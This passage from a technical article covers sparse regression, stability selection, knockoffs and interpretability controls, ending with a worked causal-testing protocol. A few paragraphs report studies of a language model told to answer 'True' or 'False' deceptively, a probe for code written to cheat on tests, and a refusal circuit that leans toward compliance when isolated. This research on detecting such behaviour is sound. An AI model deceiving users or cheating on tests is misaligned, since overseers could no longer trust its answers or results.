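The proof splits the data into two halves. An irrelevant variable is selected on one half with probability at most q/p, so it is selected on both with probability at most (q/p)². A variable selected in a share π of the subsamples must be selected on both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. An irrelevant variable therefore reaches the threshold with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and summing over p variables gives the bound.

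The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than guessing and that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. In the earlier three-variable example, X₃ breaks the second assumption because it correlates with both causes. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, though the bound was fairly reliable in experiments with the lasso. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) restates the bound so that it limits the number of variables with a low selection probability, whether or not they are irrelevant. That version does not cover irrelevant variables that the lasso selects consistently, such as X₃ at λ = 1.

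Varying the variables' units can reveal that X₃ is not a true cause. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso does this in effect by randomly changing each variable's penalty on every run, which is equivalent to rescaling the variables. Suppose that each penalty in the example is either λ or 2λ with equal probability, λ is small, and data are unlimited. The lasso then selects both causes under all eight combinations of penalties but X₃ under only five, so a selection-frequency threshold of 0.9 removes X₃. Meinshausen and Bühlmann saw the same pattern in a simulation with 200 variables, where the ordinary lasso always included the irrelevant third variable.

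None of this helps if nobody measured X₁. With a small λ, X₃ then enters the model on nearly every subsample, in any reasonable units, because the hidden common cause is present in all of them.

### Decoys with the same correlations

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) presents a method for limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that don't belong in the true model. For each variable, the analyst builds a decoy, or knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The decoy has the same correlations with the other variables as the original. The analyst then runs the lasso on the originals and decoys together.

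An irrelevant variable and its decoy are equally likely to enter the lasso path first, so the number of decoys that enter first estimates how many irrelevant originals entered before their decoys. Suppose that, among the pairs that enter above some cutoff value of λ, the original comes first in 20 and the decoy in one. The estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. The extra 1 is a safety margin. The analyst lowers the cutoff as far as possible while keeping the estimated rate within a chosen limit, then selects the originals that came first above that cutoff.

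The guarantee holds in a linear model with at least as many observations as variables. It covers cases like X₃, whose decoy has the same correlation of 0.6 with each cause, so the lasso is as likely to pick the decoy as X₃. However, with the safety margin and a limit of 10%, the method selects nothing unless at least ten originals beat their decoys.

A false discovery here means a variable whose coefficient in the full regression is zero. If X₁ is missing from the data, X₃ has a non-zero coefficient and counts as a true discovery, as would umbrella sales if nobody recorded the rain. A list with a false discovery rate of 10% can therefore consist mostly of variables that do not cause the outcome.

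### Controls with nothing to find

Some explanations look much the same whether or not a model has learned anything. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the standard checks for this problem in maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods produced similar maps anyway, so those maps could not explain what the network had learned.

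Heap and colleagues applied the random-weights check to SAEs in 2025 and found that automatic interpretability scores were about as high for random transformers as for trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Jacobian SAEs did better on a similar control that tested the sparsity of their links.

Planted irrelevant variables serve the same purpose in regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used data on vitamin production in 115 samples of bacteria, with the activity of 4,088 genes as predictors. They kept six genes unchanged and shuffled the others across samples, which cut any link with vitamin production. A lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one, and the randomised lasso ranked all six ahead.

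This control is easier than the real problem because shuffling also removes the correlations between the irrelevant genes and the six real ones. Such correlations are the main reason the lasso selects wrong variables. The six genes were chosen from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production, so the experiment doesn't show that they affect it.

When an explanation picks out parts of a neural network, the natural control is a random set of parts of the same size. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding, testing and using circuits. In one test, they fine-tuned only the 30% of a model's parameters that a ranking method considered most important. Accuracy was on average 0.001 lower than when they fine-tuned a random 30%, across 16 combinations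 of method and model. Training either 30% harmed the model's general language ability less than training all the parameters, so without the random control, the benefit of freezing the other 70% would have looked like a benefit of choosing the circuit.

### A language model with known parts

Controls with nothing to find can expose a bad method, but they can't confirm that individual matrix entries are correct. To confirm those, researchers need a system whose causal structure they already know, such as a simulated graph or the semi-synthetic transformers in InterpBench.

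Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built such a system for SAEs. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output at each token. That output is therefore a sum of eight vectors from a known list, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

The setup favoured the SAE, which had 8,192 features with eight active at a time. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The closest of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

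Good reconstruction at the correct level of sparsity was not enough to recover the model's own parts. Korznikov and colleagues set the number of active features directly, so L1 shrinkage did not cause the SAE's failure.

### Recorded interventions on genes

Simulated graphs tend to match the assumptions of the methods tested on them. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) instead uses data from real interventions. The data cover about 163,000 single cells from each of two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1. In most of the cells, experimenters had used gene editing to reduce the activity of one gene, out of 622 targeted in K562 and 383 in RPE1.

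Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark scores a learned graph against held-out interventions:

- The mean Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of gene B moves when experimenters suppress gene A, averaged over all learned arrows A → B. Higher is better.
- The false omission rate is the share of sampled gene pairs with no path from A to B in the learned graph for which suppressing A does change B. Lower is better.

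The table compares NOTEARS, with and without L1, to the baseline that sorts variables by variance before fitting lassos and to GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another.

| Method | K562 distance | K562 omissions | RPE1 distance | RPE1 omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS, linear | 0.164 | 18.8% | 0.164 | 13.8% |
| NOTEARS, linear, L1 | 0.140 | 18.8% | 0.164 | 13.8% |
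| NOTEARS, neural network | 0.139 | 17.9% | 0.138 | 11.1% |
| NOTEARS, neural network, L1 | 0.113 | 18.8% | 0.166 | 13.8% |
| Sorting by variance | 0.171 | 18.4% | 0.170 | 11.4% |
| GRNBoost | 0.133 | 12.6% | 0.110 | 11.0% |

Adding L1 to the neural-network version raised the distance on RPE1 but lowered it on K562, where results varied widely between runs. On RPE1, the penalty removed all but a handful of the learned edges. The share of learned edges that appear in databases of known gene and protein interactions rose from 16% to 98%, but the share of database edges that the method found fell from 60% to nearly zero.

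The omission rates fit this account. In an almost empty graph, nearly every pair counts as unconnected, so the omission rate is close to the share of all pairs with a detectable effect. That would explain why three versions of NOTEARS have the same rate on each cell line.

The variance-sorting baseline ranked first overall on RPE1 and third on K562, so variances seem to carry some information about causal order in these data. Chevalley and colleagues also found that methods trained on interventions did no better than those trained on passive observations.

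The benchmark can't separate direct from indirect effects. If A affects C only through B, a learned arrow A → C still scores well. It also measures average effects, so a high distance doesn't show that every arrow is right.

### Physical test rigs

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two real systems with known causal graphs. Both are computer-controlled devices in which researchers can set some variables and measure many others. Gamella et al. built the devices and checked a causal model of each by experiment.

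The rigs also let researchers hide a cause on purpose. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the light tunnel, whose graph has 38 variables and 57 arrows, to test methods that trace a disturbance to its source. With the source in the data, the method RCG scored 100% and RCD scored 90%. Removing the source from the data made it a hidden common cause, and RCG's score fell by 50 points and RCD's by 21. A new method designed for hidden causes stayed close to 88%. These are not L1 methods, but NOTEARS also assumes that the data include every common cause, and the same experiment would show how much its results depend on that assumption.

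### Faithfulness and completeness

For a circuit in a neural network, researchers can make the interventions themselves. Korznikov and colleagues calculate the two scores that Arora and colleagues used, faithfulness (ideally 1) and completeness (ideally 0), from the probability P that the model gives to its original next word:

faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model),

completeness = P(model without the circuit) / P(full model).

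The researchers set the removed neurons to zero and added neurons to each circuit until its faithfulness reached 0.95. These are four of their 16 prompts:

| Next word | Neurons needed | Completeness at that size |
|---|---|---|
| "table" | 19 | 0.01 |
| "eat" | 11 | 0.20 |
| "read" | 10 | 0.60 |
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.91 |

After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone are almost enough to produce "mirror". But the model without those three still gives "mirror" 91% of its original probability, and removing 20 neurons leaves 63%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Someone who measured only faithfulness would mistake the three neurons for the whole mechanism. In the "eat" example, removing 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged, so the low completeness there isn't a general effect of removing neurons.

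An explanation can do well on both faithfulness and completeness and still leave out causes that cancel each other. In the last section's three-part example, if we use the score in place of the probability, C alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although A and B are causes too.

### One circuit under two ablations

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. CircuitKIT uses

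F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt),

where y is usually the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The clean and corrupt values come from the full model on the original prompt and on a contrasting prompt. To measure y_circuit, the library can fill the outside parts with their activity from the contrasting prompt (patching) or set them to zero.

For indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, one circuit scored 1.00 under patching and 0.24 under zero ablation. Patching keeps activity that the two prompts share, such as general grammar processing, while zero ablation removes it. The patching score therefore measures how well the circuit accounts for the difference between the prompts, while the zero-ablation score measures whether it can work alone.

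This disagreement did not show up in the stability measurements. Circuits found from three samples had an average overlap of 0.81, but random sets of the same size would have an overlap of 0.54, because the circuits keep about 70% of the nodes at this setting. The circuit's preference for the right answer was also only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of equal size.

The disagreement was larger for a circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.85 with patching but −2.61 with zero ablation, meaning that the isolated circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones.

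Two very different circuits can also both score well. On GPT-2, a method called CD-T scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under zero ablation, but its top 15 parts included none of the 15 attention heads that earlier research identified for the task. Seth and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and measuring practical effects directly. In one pruning experiment, the ranking methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy.

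### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features used in such a prediction also cause the model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe on the layer 20 activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

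The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features to compare what the probe reads with what the model is sensitive to. For the probe, they ranked features by |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. For the model, they ranked features by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists, but chance alone would give an average of 0.02.

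They also learned a sparse mask. Each feature received a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimised

MSE(Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ), m) + λΣᵢ aᵢ,

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and m is the probe's output, both sides of the error being divided by the standard deviation of m. The last term is an L1 penalty. Unlike the first ranking, the mask takes into account how active each feature is, but nothing in its objective refers to the model's answers.

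The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| L1-learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best match to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from garbled output. The size of the edit also doesn't explain why the best-matching features did worse than those high on both rankings, because removing the best-matching features took away more of the layer's activity (13.9%, against 5.7%).

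A feature's weight in a predictor is a poor measure of its effect on the model. A feature can align with the probe's direction but rarely be active, or it can change the probe's output without changing the model's answer much.

Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction was already causal. This suggests that the mask succeeded because its 16 features carry most of that direction's signal, rather than because an L1 fit finds causes. If a probe predicted well from a direction the model doesn't use, the same objective would select features that have no effect on the model's answers. The mask also favours active features, so part of its advantage could come from making a larger edit.

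When the researchers removed the features high on both rankings, the model's answers flipped on 90 of 800 statements. Of those flips, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features push the model towards "True", and removing them doesn't make it honest. On held-out statements, with slightly larger sets, removing these features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe reads, a narrower gap than before, and 1.0% for random features.

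Testing features only on an SAE's reconstruction can make their effect look much larger than it is. For a second probe, for code written to cheat on tests, the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the signal. Removing the mask's top 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions from the reconstruction but only 2.1% of its predictions from the real activations.

### A worked protocol

Suppose that a brewery has records of 1,000 batches, with 40 settings and five measures of quality. A sparse matrix of settings against measures has 200 possible entries. An analyst who wants to read it as a list of causes could proceed as follows, with invented results:

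1. **State the claim.** Before fitting, the analyst writes down what an entry means: changing this setting by one standard deviation, with the others fixed, changes this measure. The analyst also fixes the units and reserves a budget for test batches.
2. **Fit.** A lasso for each measure, with λ chosen by prediction error, leaves 30 entries.
3. **Check stability.** The analyst refits on 100 random halves, limiting λ so that an average of 15 entries enter, and keeps the 12 that appear at least 90% of the time. The bound on false selections is 15²/(0.8 × 200), or 1.4, if its assumptions hold.
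4. **Run a control.** The analyst shuffles the quality records across batches and repeats the second and third steps. If this returns close to 12 entries, the matrix is worthless. Here it returns none.
5. **Intervene.** For each of the 12 entries, and for 20 of the 188 zeros picked at random, the brewery sets the relevant setting high or low by coin toss in new batches. Eight of the 12 entries show an effect, and so do three of the 20 zeros.

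Four stable entries have turned out to be proxies or effects too small to detect. The zeros are a larger problem, because if 15% of them are wrong, the matrix omits about 28 effects and lists eight. That estimate is rough because it comes from only twenty tests, and the 95% range is 6 to 71 omitted effects. The brewery should test more zeros before it treats any of them as evidence that a setting doesn't matter.

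Inside a neural network, the last step is an ablation, which takes very little compute. The analyst can test every entry on prompts not used in the fit, with at least two replacement values, and remove the supposedly unimportant parts both individually and in groups.
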